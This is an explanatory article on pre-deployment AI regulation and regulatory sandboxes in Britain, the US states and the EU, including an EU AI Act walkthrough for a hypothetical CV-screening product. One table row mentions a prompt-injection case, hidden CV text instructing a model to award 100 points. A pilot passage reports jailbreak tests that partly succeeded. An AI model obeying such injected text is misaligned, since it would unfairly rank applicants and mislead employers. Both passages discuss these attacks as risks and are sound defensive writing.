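# Regulatory sandboxes and pre-deployment safety rules for AI: can compliance be enforced while the technology changes?

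## Pre-deployment rules, regulatory sandboxes and the problem of speed

Pre-deployment rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are laws that require a developer, before it releases an AI system or puts it to use, to obtain a permit, run tests, show that the system meets a technical standard, or only publish a document. Governments have long regulated medicines, aircraft and electrical goods in this way. Those products change fairly little once they are on sale, whereas leading AI developers replace their models every few months, and a rule that fits one model may fit its successor badly. Lawmakers and scholars therefore dispute whether anyone can enforce such rules strictly, and how much strict enforcement would hold back research and innovation. Some laws try to reduce this problem with a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited scheme in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision.

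### Who can stop a release

Perez and Xie's taxonomy of regulation has 36 categories and separates command-and-control rules from information-based ones. A fuller account of the same scheme by George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center classes reporting requirements, notice before sale, approval before sale and prohibition as command-and-control. That class is too broad for a question about enforcement, because it groups rules that can block a release with reporting requirements, which a developer can meet and still release its model the same day. Ordering the rules by who can stop a release is more useful.

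| Type of rule | What happens before release | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The developer applies and waits for permission | A public authority |
| Conformity assessment by an outside body | An independent body checks the product against the legal requirements | The outside body, by withholding its certificate |
| Conformity assessment by the provider | The provider checks its own product and declares that it complies | The provider; an authority can step in afterwards |
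| Compulsory testing without a veto | The developer must let a government body test the model | The developer |
| Disclosure rule | The developer must publish or report its safety practices | The developer |
| Voluntary testing | The developer may offer the model for testing | The developer |

Under licensing, a product stays off the market until the agency approves it, so the developer bears the consequences of delay. Under notice before sale, the developer informs the authority and can usually go ahead unless the authority objects in time, so a slow agency loses its chance to object. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for licensing, which it calls "approval regulation", for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), but concedes that significant work is needed before such a regime can be effective.

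Conformity assessment comes from European product law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies it to "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applicants. Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that the Act does not require a public authority to evaluate and authorise these systems. The provider can follow harmonised standards, European technical standards that carry a presumption of legal compliance. It completes the assessment procedure, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. When a provider assesses its own system, the law forbids releasing it if it does not comply, but nobody outside the company has to examine it before it goes on sale.

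Compulsory testing, disclosure rules and voluntary testing all leave the release decision to the developer, but they differ in how much other people learn. A government tester with a right to examine every model may find a danger that the developer missed, and can warn the public or press for a delay, though a bad result has no legal force of its own. A disclosure rule provides only the developer's account of its own practices, and an authority can punish a missing or false account. Under voluntary testing, the developer can decline, or stop offering models after an unwelcome finding. A warning that customers heed may matter more than a power to block a release that an agency never uses.

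### Two meanings of "sandbox"

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of firms in British financial markets, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. *Regulatory sandbox*, the FCA's report to the Treasury setting out the plan, describes a "safe space" for testing products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". Ahern traces the idea to Sir Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of new medicines.

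The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines regulatory sandboxes in general as "controlled experiments with selected participants over defined periods of time". The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) describes a process in which a firm first applies with a test plan and a plan for limiting risks. The regulator and the firm then agree on the period, the data to collect, the measures of success and how the firm will exit. The firm runs the test and reports on it. At the end, the regulator evaluates the results and the firm leaves the scheme.

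Definitions of a regulatory sandbox differ on whether the firm also gets relief from ordinary rules. The OECD toolkit describes a temporary waiver, or some flexibility, as typical. Financial regulators have disagreed on this, according to Ahern, and some refuse any relaxation. *Chapter VI* of the EU AI Act requires member states to set up AI regulatory sandboxes. The Act defines a sandbox as "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority" for developing and testing innovative systems, and the definition doesn't include a waiver. Ahern reads the Act as giving participants neither relaxed rules nor a presumption of conformity when they leave. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, instead expect temporary exemptions from duties such as documentation and logging, provided fundamental rights are not at risk. All these versions include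 supervision and a time limit, so it is safer to define a sandbox by those two features and treat relief from rules as optional.

A regulatory sandbox therefore has no row in the table above. It operates alongside whatever rule applies, and a firm that leaves the sandbox must normally still meet that rule. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that participation in the EU is also voluntary.

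Programmers use "sandbox" to mean something else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Sandbox* glossary entry, defines it as "a restricted, controlled execution environment" that keeps untrusted software away from resources it has no authorisation to use. AI testers need such environments because a model that can write and run code might damage real systems during a test. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tools for building them. "Isolated test environment" is the clearer name. A regulatory sandbox doesn't require one, since a bank can try out a product on real customers without an isolated computer. Laboratories can also test models in isolated environments without any regulator knowing.

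Regulatory and technical sandboxes are easy to confuse because, as Buscemi and colleagues find, a growing number of European projects carry the label "AI sandbox", some of them purely technical. Some schemes are both. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* gives Britain's "supercharged sandbox" as an example of a hybrid, in which participants get regulatory oversight and testing infrastructure.

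### Acting too early and acting too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so; yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the car's design and use, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, which Collingridge called entrenchment, and changing it meant changing them as well.

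Because prediction fails, Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that later writers have neglected his other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open so that society depends on no single one. A regulatory sandbox fits his advice on corrigibility fairly well because it is a small trial held while changes are still cheap. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can estimate early on how much of it is worth paying for, because nobody can foresee the harm. He also thinks most technologies fall between the dilemma's two extremes. For example, the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

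That last point applies directly to AI models. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, and this vagueness becomes a problem when a new model appears every few months. A version that does the old tasks somewhat better resembles the electric car. A model with a new capability may leave the regulator knowing as little about its effects as regulators knew about the car's in 1908, while businesses built on earlier models already resist any change.

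*Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well since the 1970s, particularly where a new technology causes harm through a familiar mechanism. A new engine, for example, still emits known pollutants. The article finds control harder where the mechanism is also new, where the harm depends heavily on how people respond, or where the technology consists of "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. A program that reads X-rays seems to be one of the easier cases, because doctors know what a missed tumour does, but a general-purpose model looks much more like the hard ones.

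The pacing problem is that technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. It concerns only speed, whereas Collingridge's dilemma concerns knowledge and power. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, a standard statement of the problem, Marchant (2011) argues that lawmaking is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked, agencies must complete a growing amount of required analysis, and courts take years to decide a case. He says the gap leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

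The Delaney Clause, one of his examples, shows how an obsolete rule survives. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, the US Congress banned every food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators knew about the problem for much of the time before Congress changed the law in 1996, but when they tried to exempt trivial risks, the courts blocked them.

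Marchant saw two ways out, slowing the technology or speeding up the law, and he thought the first highly unlikely given the historical record. The idea of slowing the technology has since returned to the debate. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, under the title "We Must Pace the Frontier", and similarly titled proposals for US regulation from the AI Futures Project.

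Not everyone accepts that law must lag behind technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a well-designed legal system rarely needs to change for a new technology ("Fraud is still fraud"), and that premature rules may lock in early designs. An expert who took part in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI governance, called the inevitable lag "an old argument and not universally true", since a law can be neutral between technologies. The same survey also raises the opposite worry, that if regulators wait for wide adoption, the market may settle into an unsafe state that is even harder to change. The neutrality argument works well for a general prohibition on fraud, which can outlast many inventions, but a duty to pass a specified safety test before release is more exposed to technological change because somebody has to write the test.

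### Three time spans and five questions

"The law is too slow" can refer to at least three spans of time. Rule-making time runs from the decision to regulate until the rule takes effect. Review time is how long an authority, an outside body or the developer itself needs to judge one product. The version interval is the time until the product's next version appears. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI with a physical body, makes a related division into observational, institutional and distributive lags, and proposes measuring institutional lag by response time. For rules that apply before release, response time needs to be divided further into the time taken to make a standard and the time taken to apply it, because the two can differ greatly.

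Suppose, for example, that a country bans the sale of any chat model until an agency has checked that it refuses to help poisoners. Officials write a test of 500 questions about toxic substances. Drafting, consultation and the vote take three years, and a developer releases a new version every four months, so nine versions appear before the rule takes effect. By then the models can also search suppliers' catalogues and place orders for users, and none of the 500 questions covers this. The agency reviews each version in ten days, and every version passes. If revising the test takes two more years, another six versions will pass the same way. Doubling the agency's staff might cut the review to five days, but the test would still not cover the new abilities.

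An agency could also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its standard current but reviewing too slowly. If it rewrote its test every month but took six months over each review, its approval would arrive two months after the developer had a successor ready.

The legislature might avoid the first failure with a general rule that no model may give poisoners material help by any means. That rule would cover the models that place orders. But the agency would have to decide what counts as material help, and which tests would reveal it, for each new model. Review would therefore take up some of the time saved in rule-making, and developers would find the outcome harder to predict. Ahern describes a similar problem in the AI Act, whose principles apply across all sectors and leave providers uncertain how to comply.

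Such regimes can be compared by asking five questions. The first is what triggers the duty. The trigger might be a system's intended use, the computing power used to train it, or simply its being offered to the public. A trigger that names a technical quantity can go out of date, just as a test can. The second question is who judges, which might be an authority, an outside body or the developer. The answer determines who can stop a release and whose expertise has to keep up with the technology.

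For AI, probably the hardest of the five is what happens when the product changes. If every update counts as a new product, the developer must wait for a review each time or hold back improvements, including fixes for safety faults. If no update counts, the approval is soon based on a model that nobody uses any more. Most workable rules have to require a new review for some updates but not others, and often only the developer knows which kind a given change is.

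The fourth question is what sanction follows a breach. A fine, an order to withdraw the product and a refusal of permission apply at different times, and a large maximum fine has little effect if no authority has the staff or evidence to impose it. The last question is how long each of the three spans takes. The process can take longer than the statutory deadline suggests, since an agency may stop the clock while it waits for more information, and a developer may spend months preparing before the clock starts.

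## The British financial sandbox and the AI sandboxes modelled on it

Britain has the longest record of running regulatory sandboxes, and much of what researchers have measured about them comes from the scheme that the FCA opened in 2016. With some exceptions, a firm must obtain authorisation from the FCA or register with it before carrying on regulated financial business in the UK. The sandbox keeps that rule in force, but lets a firm obtain a narrow authorisation for a small trial with real customers and gives it an official to consult during the trial.

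### From application to exit

The sandbox is voluntary, and most firms that apply do not get in. The FCA judges applicants on five criteria: "in scope", "genuine innovation", "consumer benefit", "readiness" and "need for support". Readiness means that a firm has researched the rules that may apply to it and has a testing plan with objectives, parameters and success criteria. The FCA's list of points against an applicant includes possible harm to consumers or markets, and products that help people get round regulatory or tax obligations.

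According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff first take two to three weeks to decide whether an application deserves a full assessment. A panel of senior officials then aims to decide within 8 to 12 weeks. A successful firm has about four weeks to prepare the test with its case officer. An unauthorised firm that plans a regulated activity must apply separately for a restricted authorisation, which allows it to test the product only as agreed. The test normally lasts about six months. The firm then leaves the sandbox and has three months to submit a final report. A firm with a restricted authorisation must apply again to have the restrictions lifted.

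Even without the authorisation step, these targets add up to nine or ten months from application to the end of the test, which is longer than a leading AI model usually stays current.

The FCA offers firms in its sandbox several tools, including relief from rules. It can waive or modify one of its own rules for the test if the rule is "overly difficult", but it cannot waive national or international law. Where neither a waiver nor formal guidance is possible, it can issue a "no enforcement action" letter, which promises not to discipline the firm over the test while it lasts. The letter does not limit the firm's liability to consumers. Firms can also ask for an "informal steer" on how the rules might apply, but they follow it at their own risk because the FCA reserves the right to change its mind.

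The main protection for customers is the trial's small scale, since the testing plan limits how long it runs and how many people take part. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) adds that applicants need consumer safeguards and a means of redress, but that the FCA does not insure anyone against loss. The firm is responsible if its product harms a customer.

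In reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA (2026) gave these figures:

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, July 2016 to June 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the last cohort, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| Year to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| Year to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| Year to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The recent figures may still rise a little, because some applications were awaiting a decision. Applications nearly tripled in the last year, while the number of places hardly changed. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance data, 59% of declined applicants did not need the support and 58% were not offering a genuine innovation (a firm can fail on both). A scheme that gives about 15 firms a year several months of official attention can help a regulator write better rules, but it cannot replace those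 rules because it is too small to take in every firm that builds a product on AI.

### What the studies measured

After the sandbox's first year, the FCA reported that 90% of firms that had finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, according to *FCA regulatory sandbox* from the legal news service CMS Law-Now. That figure had no comparison group, and firms good enough to be admitted might have launched anyway.

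Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later but had not yet done so, because a plain before-and-after comparison could mistake a booming market for an effect of the sandbox. They took firms from the first five cohorts, which entered between 2016 and 2019, and used a commercial database to track their fundraising from 2014 to mid-2019. Removing large companies and incomplete records left 56 firms. They also controlled for fixed differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same quarter. By this comparison, capital raised rose by 14.8% after entry, which they put at about $700,000 for an average deal. The probability that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%.

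The direction of the 15% result is more reliable than its size. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of the quarterly observations, and because zero has no logarithm, the authors used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. This makes the size of the estimate depend on the unit of money. When a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, the outcome rises by 0.69 if the unit is a million dollars and by 13.8 if it is a single dollar. The result for the probability of raising money does not depend on the unit.

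Selection is a harder problem. The FCA picks firms for innovation and readiness, and investors look for much the same things. Comparing early entrants with later ones removes part of this problem, because the FCA eventually chose all of them. But a firm may enter just when its product has become ready to sell, or may put off raising money until the FCA has accepted it. Cornelli and colleagues mention both possibilities and caution that entry is not random. They also compared sandbox firms with 158 firms of similar age, industry and location that never entered, and got almost the same figure, 15.1%, but this matching cannot account for the quality of a firm's idea. Comparing accepted firms with those the FCA only just refused would be more informative, but the FCA does not publish the names of the firms it turns down.

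Even if the effect is real, it may arise because investors treat acceptance into the sandbox as the regulator's endorsement, whatever happens in the test. Funding was already significantly higher in the first quarter after entry, when a six-month test was at most half finished. Because the gains were larger for small and young firms and came especially from foreign and first-time investors, the authors think that supervision also gave investors better information. That is plausible, but investors who know little about a firm are also the most likely to rely on the regulator's acceptance of it.

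Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate the effect of the sandbox from the FCA's selection of firms. They paired each sandbox start-up with another of the same age and industry, then estimated how the sandbox firms differed from their pairs overall and how they changed after entry. Sandbox firms had more employees and were more likely to raise money, but the study found no statistically significant change after entry. In the raw figures, sandbox firms raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards. The sandbox firms seem to have done better because the FCA picked stronger firms, not because taking part helped them. However, the fundraising sample had only 38 sandbox firms, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a gain as large as the 3.1 points in the other study, so the two papers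 conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Hellmann and colleagues did find a benefit outside the sandbox. Two to three quarters after a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in the same industry. Imitation might explain this. They cite a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could then expect similar treatment. If so, the sandbox may be most useful for producing answers from the regulator that other firms can reuse.

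None of these outcomes measures safety. Investors back products they expect to sell, and a loan that misleads borrowers may sell well for a time. In Cornelli and colleagues' study, 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, against 60% of the matched firms, but a firm that survives may still harm its customers. To find out whether the sandbox protects customers, a researcher would need data on complaints, losses and compensation for sandbox firms and a comparison group, which neither study has. Cornelli and colleagues wrote that the scheme, which more than 50 countries had already copied, was too young for anyone to judge its effect on consumers or competition.

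### Britain's AI schemes

The FCA now runs two AI schemes alongside the original sandbox. The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms that are still experimenting access to data sets, NVIDIA computing and AI software. The FCA says it accepted 23 firms from 132 applications for the first cohort. A firm that only experiments on data has no customers to harm and needs little relief from the rules.

AI Live Testing offers regulatory support and oversight to firms planning "imminent market deployment", with technical help from a testing company called Advai, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026). The first cohort joined in October 2025. Eight more firms followed in April 2026, and Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026) names Barclays, Experian, Lloyds Banking Group and UBS among them. Established companies like these probably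 want advice more than permission to operate. As in the original sandbox, the FCA cannot waive legislation for them. According to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025), an evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027.

The AI Growth Lab would go much further. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first proposed it in a call for evidence, *AI Growth Lab*, which closed in January 2026. A briefing by the law firm RPC, *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*, describes two possible designs: a central lab run by the government or separate labs run by regulators. Under the proposal, firms would work under licences that the authorities could suspend, and some protections could not be waived. DSIT announced the lab in June 2026, with the Ministry of Justice leading a rollout in the legal sector, according to a note by the law firm Howard Kennedy, *The UK's AI Growth Lab*.

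The lab does not yet have its most important power. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses, describes plans to "temporarily modify or disapply legislation" for approved firms, and to make the change permanent if a trial goes well. Ministers intend to get this power through a Regulating for Growth Bill, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) says it will be ready for use in 2027. Until Parliament grants it, firms can test only within existing law and any waivers regulators can already give.

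Firms will also have to wait for rules to be made under the new power. In the UK government's outline, officials identify a law that obstructs a product, the government legislates for a sandbox, and only then can firms apply. Each trial will have a time limit, but the government has not set a standard length. Officials will be able to pause or stop a trial if risks emerge. The government promises "clear responsibilities and protections set out upfront", but does not say who would compensate an injured customer.

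### Utah, Texas and the SANDBOX Act

Two American states can already grant waivers for AI. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an office that negotiates a "regulatory mitigation" agreement with each firm. The agreement can reduce fines, give the firm time to correct a breach before any penalty, and specify when the firm must compensate users. Under the Act as passed, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it once for another 12. The firm must obey every rule that the agreement does not expressly change. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

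The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, is more generous. It lets a firm test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence or registration that state law would otherwise require. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish the firm for breaking a waived rule. The state cannot waive the Act's own prohibitions, such as its ban on AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime. Participants report every quarter. The protection covers action by the state, not customers' claims for damages.

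Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to apply the idea to federal regulations. Under the bill, companies would apply through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from agency rules that stand in the way of their products. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times, for a total of ten years. Because the bill deals with agency rules, injured people could presumably still sue for negligence. But they might find it harder to win, because American courts often treat the breach of a safety regulation as evidence of negligence, and a firm cannot easily breach a regulation that the agency has waived.

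### Knowledge or deregulation

The argument for waivers is that nobody can show a rule is unnecessary while every firm has to obey it, but exempting a few firms makes it possible to test the rule. The UK government also complains of high costs and long approvals "before testing can even begin". The argument is strongest for rules that lawmakers wrote with an older technology in mind. The government's examples include autonomous ships, and a supervised voyage would provide evidence about a crewless ship that no public consultation could. Similarly, *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*, by the trade association techUK, welcomes the lab as a way for companies to develop and deploy AI safely.

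Keeping a trial small limits the damage it can do, but also makes it a poor way to discover rare harms. If 1,000 customers use a product under a waiver and none suffers serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. That would be 3,000 people among a million customers. Officials also choose promising firms and watch them closely, so a good result under supervision is weak evidence about less careful firms that would later use the same freedom unsupervised.

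Opponents regard waivers as disguised deregulation. In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". In Britain, *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports concerns about safeguards in the government's plan, although industry groups welcomed it.

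The charge fits some schemes much better than others. An FCA waiver covers only the FCA's own rules and ends with the small test it was granted for, so the rule applies again unless somebody changes it. A ten-year waiver is hard to describe as an experiment. It would outlast many generations of AI models, and by its end businesses would depend on the exemption, which is the entrenchment that Collingridge warned about. Utah's and Texas's time limits are shorter, though 36 months is still a long time in AI.

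The AI Growth Lab is harder to classify because its trials are temporary, but ministers want successful ones to lead to permanent changes in the law. Much will depend on how they define success. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the same bill would give regulators a stronger duty to consider growth, though without undermining core objectives such as safety. If officials judge trials by investment and sales, they will repeat the mistake of treating the funding studies as evidence of safety. They could avoid this by deciding before each trial which harms to count, and by comparing the results with those of firms that still follow the rule.

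## The EU's rules for high-risk AI and its national sandboxes

Sandboxes in Britain and the American states mostly help firms with rules written for older products. The European Union instead wrote a new law for AI, the AI Act, and included sandboxes mainly to help firms comply with it. Suppose a company in Ghent with 40 employees sells Shortlist, a program that reads CVs, scores each applicant out of 100 and shows the employer the best twenty. Shortlist runs on a language model that the company rents from a large AI developer. The company's main duties under the Act start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the EU first planned.

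### How a CV screener reaches the market

The company first has to work out whether Shortlist is high-risk. The Act's Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, alongside credit scoring and the marking of exams. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, so a program that only converted CVs into a common format might not count as high-risk. But Shortlist is high-risk because it evaluates people automatically from their personal data, which makes any listed system high-risk under the Act.

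This trigger still applies when the technology changes because it depends on the purpose for which the company sells the program. Shortlist therefore stays high-risk whichever language model it runs on. Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems.

| Article | Subject | What it means for Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | The company identifies foreseeable harms, such as the unfair rejection of older applicants, and reduces them for as long as the product is in use |
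| 10 | Data | Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must look for bias in them |
| 11 | Technical documentation | The company writes a file on the system before release and keeps it up to date |
| 12 | Record-keeping | The program logs events automatically, so that somebody can trace a fault later |
| 13 | Transparency | Instructions tell the employer what the program is for, how accurate it is and where it may fail |
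| 14 | Human oversight | A recruiter must be able to interpret a score, override it and stop the program |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The program must work consistently and resist manipulation, such as hidden text in a CV that tells the model to award 100 points |

None of these articles sets a numerical threshold for compliance. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If Shortlist scores women with career breaks six points lower than men with the same experience, the company must look for the gap and act on it, but the Act doesn't specify how small the gap must be. The EU left such details to harmonised standards. A company may comply without following a standard, but it then loses the presumption of compliance and has to defend its own interpretation.

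Before release, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, which include having a strategy for regulatory compliance, and checks its technical file against Articles 9 to 15. It then draws up a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers Shortlist in an EU database. Of the systems covered by Annex III, only biometric ones may need an assessment by an outside body.

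A national market surveillance authority can later inspect the file, order corrections or have the product withdrawn. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A software group with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. The Ghent company, with a turnover of €8 million, could pay up to €240,000, but an order to withdraw its only product would probably hurt it much more.

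### When an update needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical file.

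Suppose Shortlist retrains itself every month on recruiters' decisions. If the original file describes the data, the parts of the program that may change and how much its performance may change, retraining within those limits needs no new assessment. If the company starts selling Shortlist as a tool for choosing whom to dismiss, its purpose has changed and the company must assess it again.

The rented language model is the hard case. After eight months, its developer releases a successor and announces that it will switch off the old version. The exception for learning systems does not fit well, because Shortlist changes when its model is replaced, not through learning. The company might argue that it foresaw the replacement, but a line in the file about "moving to newer versions" would hardly be enough, since nobody could have measured the performance of a model that did not yet exist. It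 might also argue that the new model leaves compliance unaffected, but to know that, it would have to run most of the tests that a new assessment requires.

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, and much depends on how strictly they treat a change of model. Even strict guidelines would not stop updates, because a company that assesses its own product doesn't have to wait for official approval and could finish in weeks if its tests are largely automatic. But the company also decides whether an update was substantial, and it has an obvious incentive to decide that it wasn't. An authority would normally discover a wrong decision only through an inspection, a complaint or an accident.

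### The same product in a sandbox

If Belgium had a working sandbox, the company could apply to it before releasing Shortlist. The authority would have three months to decide, according to the online copy of *Article 58* at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The company and the authority would then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the "objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements". Buscemi and colleagues divide the process into 29 activities, from advice before the application to monitoring after the exit. They distinguish a basic version, in which officials only give legal guidance, from an extended one that adds technical tests.

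Shortlist might run for four months at three employers while recruiters also read every CV. Officials would advise on the Act and help look for risks to applicants' rights. If they found a significant risk, the company would have to reduce it. If no effective remedy existed, the authority could suspend the test or end the company's participation.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* explains that participants who follow the authority's guidance are not fined for breaching the Act, but remain liable for damage to third parties. To be protected from fines, the company must also act in good faith and keep to its plan. The protection covers other laws only if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in the sandbox and gave guidance. A data protection authority that stayed outside the sandbox could still fine the company for misusing CVs, and a rejected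 applicant could still sue for discrimination.

Article 59 allows some sandbox participants to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. It applies only to systems that serve a substantial public interest in certain areas, such as public health, energy or transport, so a commercial CV screener is unlikely to qualify. *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a CybeRights Center policy note that collects the views of academics, officials and practitioners, recommends that authorities record why a project needs such data and which alternatives it tried first, so that the provision does not become a loophole.

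At the end, the company receives written proof of what it did and an exit report on the results. Authorities and outside assessment bodies must take both documents into account favourably. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, expects them to help firms write their technical documentation and save considerable time later (*Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded*, 2026). The saving would be greatest for products that need an outside body's certificate. Shortlist doesn't need one, so its exit report would mostly serve as evidence in a later inspection. If the company had replaced the language model by then, the report would describe the old one.

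A pilot with a real product gives some idea of what technical testing can add. According to the European Commission, the EU-funded project EUSAiR ran pilots from October 2025 to April 2026. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes one involving an Italian start-up's chatbot, which helps organisations write the data protection impact assessments that EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. Testers from a Luxembourg research institute ran StrongReject, a public test of resistance to manipulative prompts, and found that a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks worked. Their results contributed to an official exit report.

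Legal advice alone would probably have missed that fault. The pilot still falls well short of a full trial of the system, because the EUSAiR consortium stood in for the regulator and the software that runs and logs the tests was not itself tested from end to end. Buscemi and colleagues also see a conflict of interest, because a provider that helps choose the tests can make its product look good by leaving some out. Their software records the selection so an official can see what was not tested, but they leave open who should make the final choice.

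### Spain's pilot and the other countries

Spain has gone furthest. Marcelin reports that its sandbox opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk systems, and that the Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA, used the experience to publish guidance that December. The OECD describes 16 non-binding guides that participants, technical advisers, authorities and a group of experts developed together. They cover subjects such as risk management, human oversight and technical documentation, and include checklists. Any firm can use them, which matters more than the direct help to twelve providers. In Britain, too, the clearest benefit of the financial sandbox may have been answers other firms could reuse.

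Participants in the pilot were practising for duties that did not yet bind them, so the pilot could not test how firms behave when a breach can lead to a fine. The guides also don't show whether the twelve systems became any safer.

The number of working sandboxes elsewhere depends partly on what one counts. According to Marcelin, Ahern found that only Spain's was operating in August 2025. Five countries were building one, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not communicated any plans (the figures add up to 26 of the 27 members). The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) also counted one operational sandbox in May 2026. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* lists Denmark's as operational too. The Danish scheme began with advice on data protection law, which may explain the disagreement.

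Lithuania may be a third country with a working sandbox. Its official website, Lithuania.lt, announced plans for €3 million in EU funding, access to high-performance computers and specialist advice for selected companies from the first quarter of 2026, but the count in May did not confirm that this had happened. One country certainly has a working sandbox, or two if Denmark's counts, and perhaps a few more have opened since.

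### Late standards and a postponed law

The standards meant to detail the high-risk duties fell far behind schedule. The European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request.

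That first standard covers quality management, and the rest are still in preparation. The Ghent company could use it to organise its procedures, but the standard contains no guidance on how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July, entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the duties for systems like Shortlist would have begun.

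| Obligation | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one working sandbox for each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

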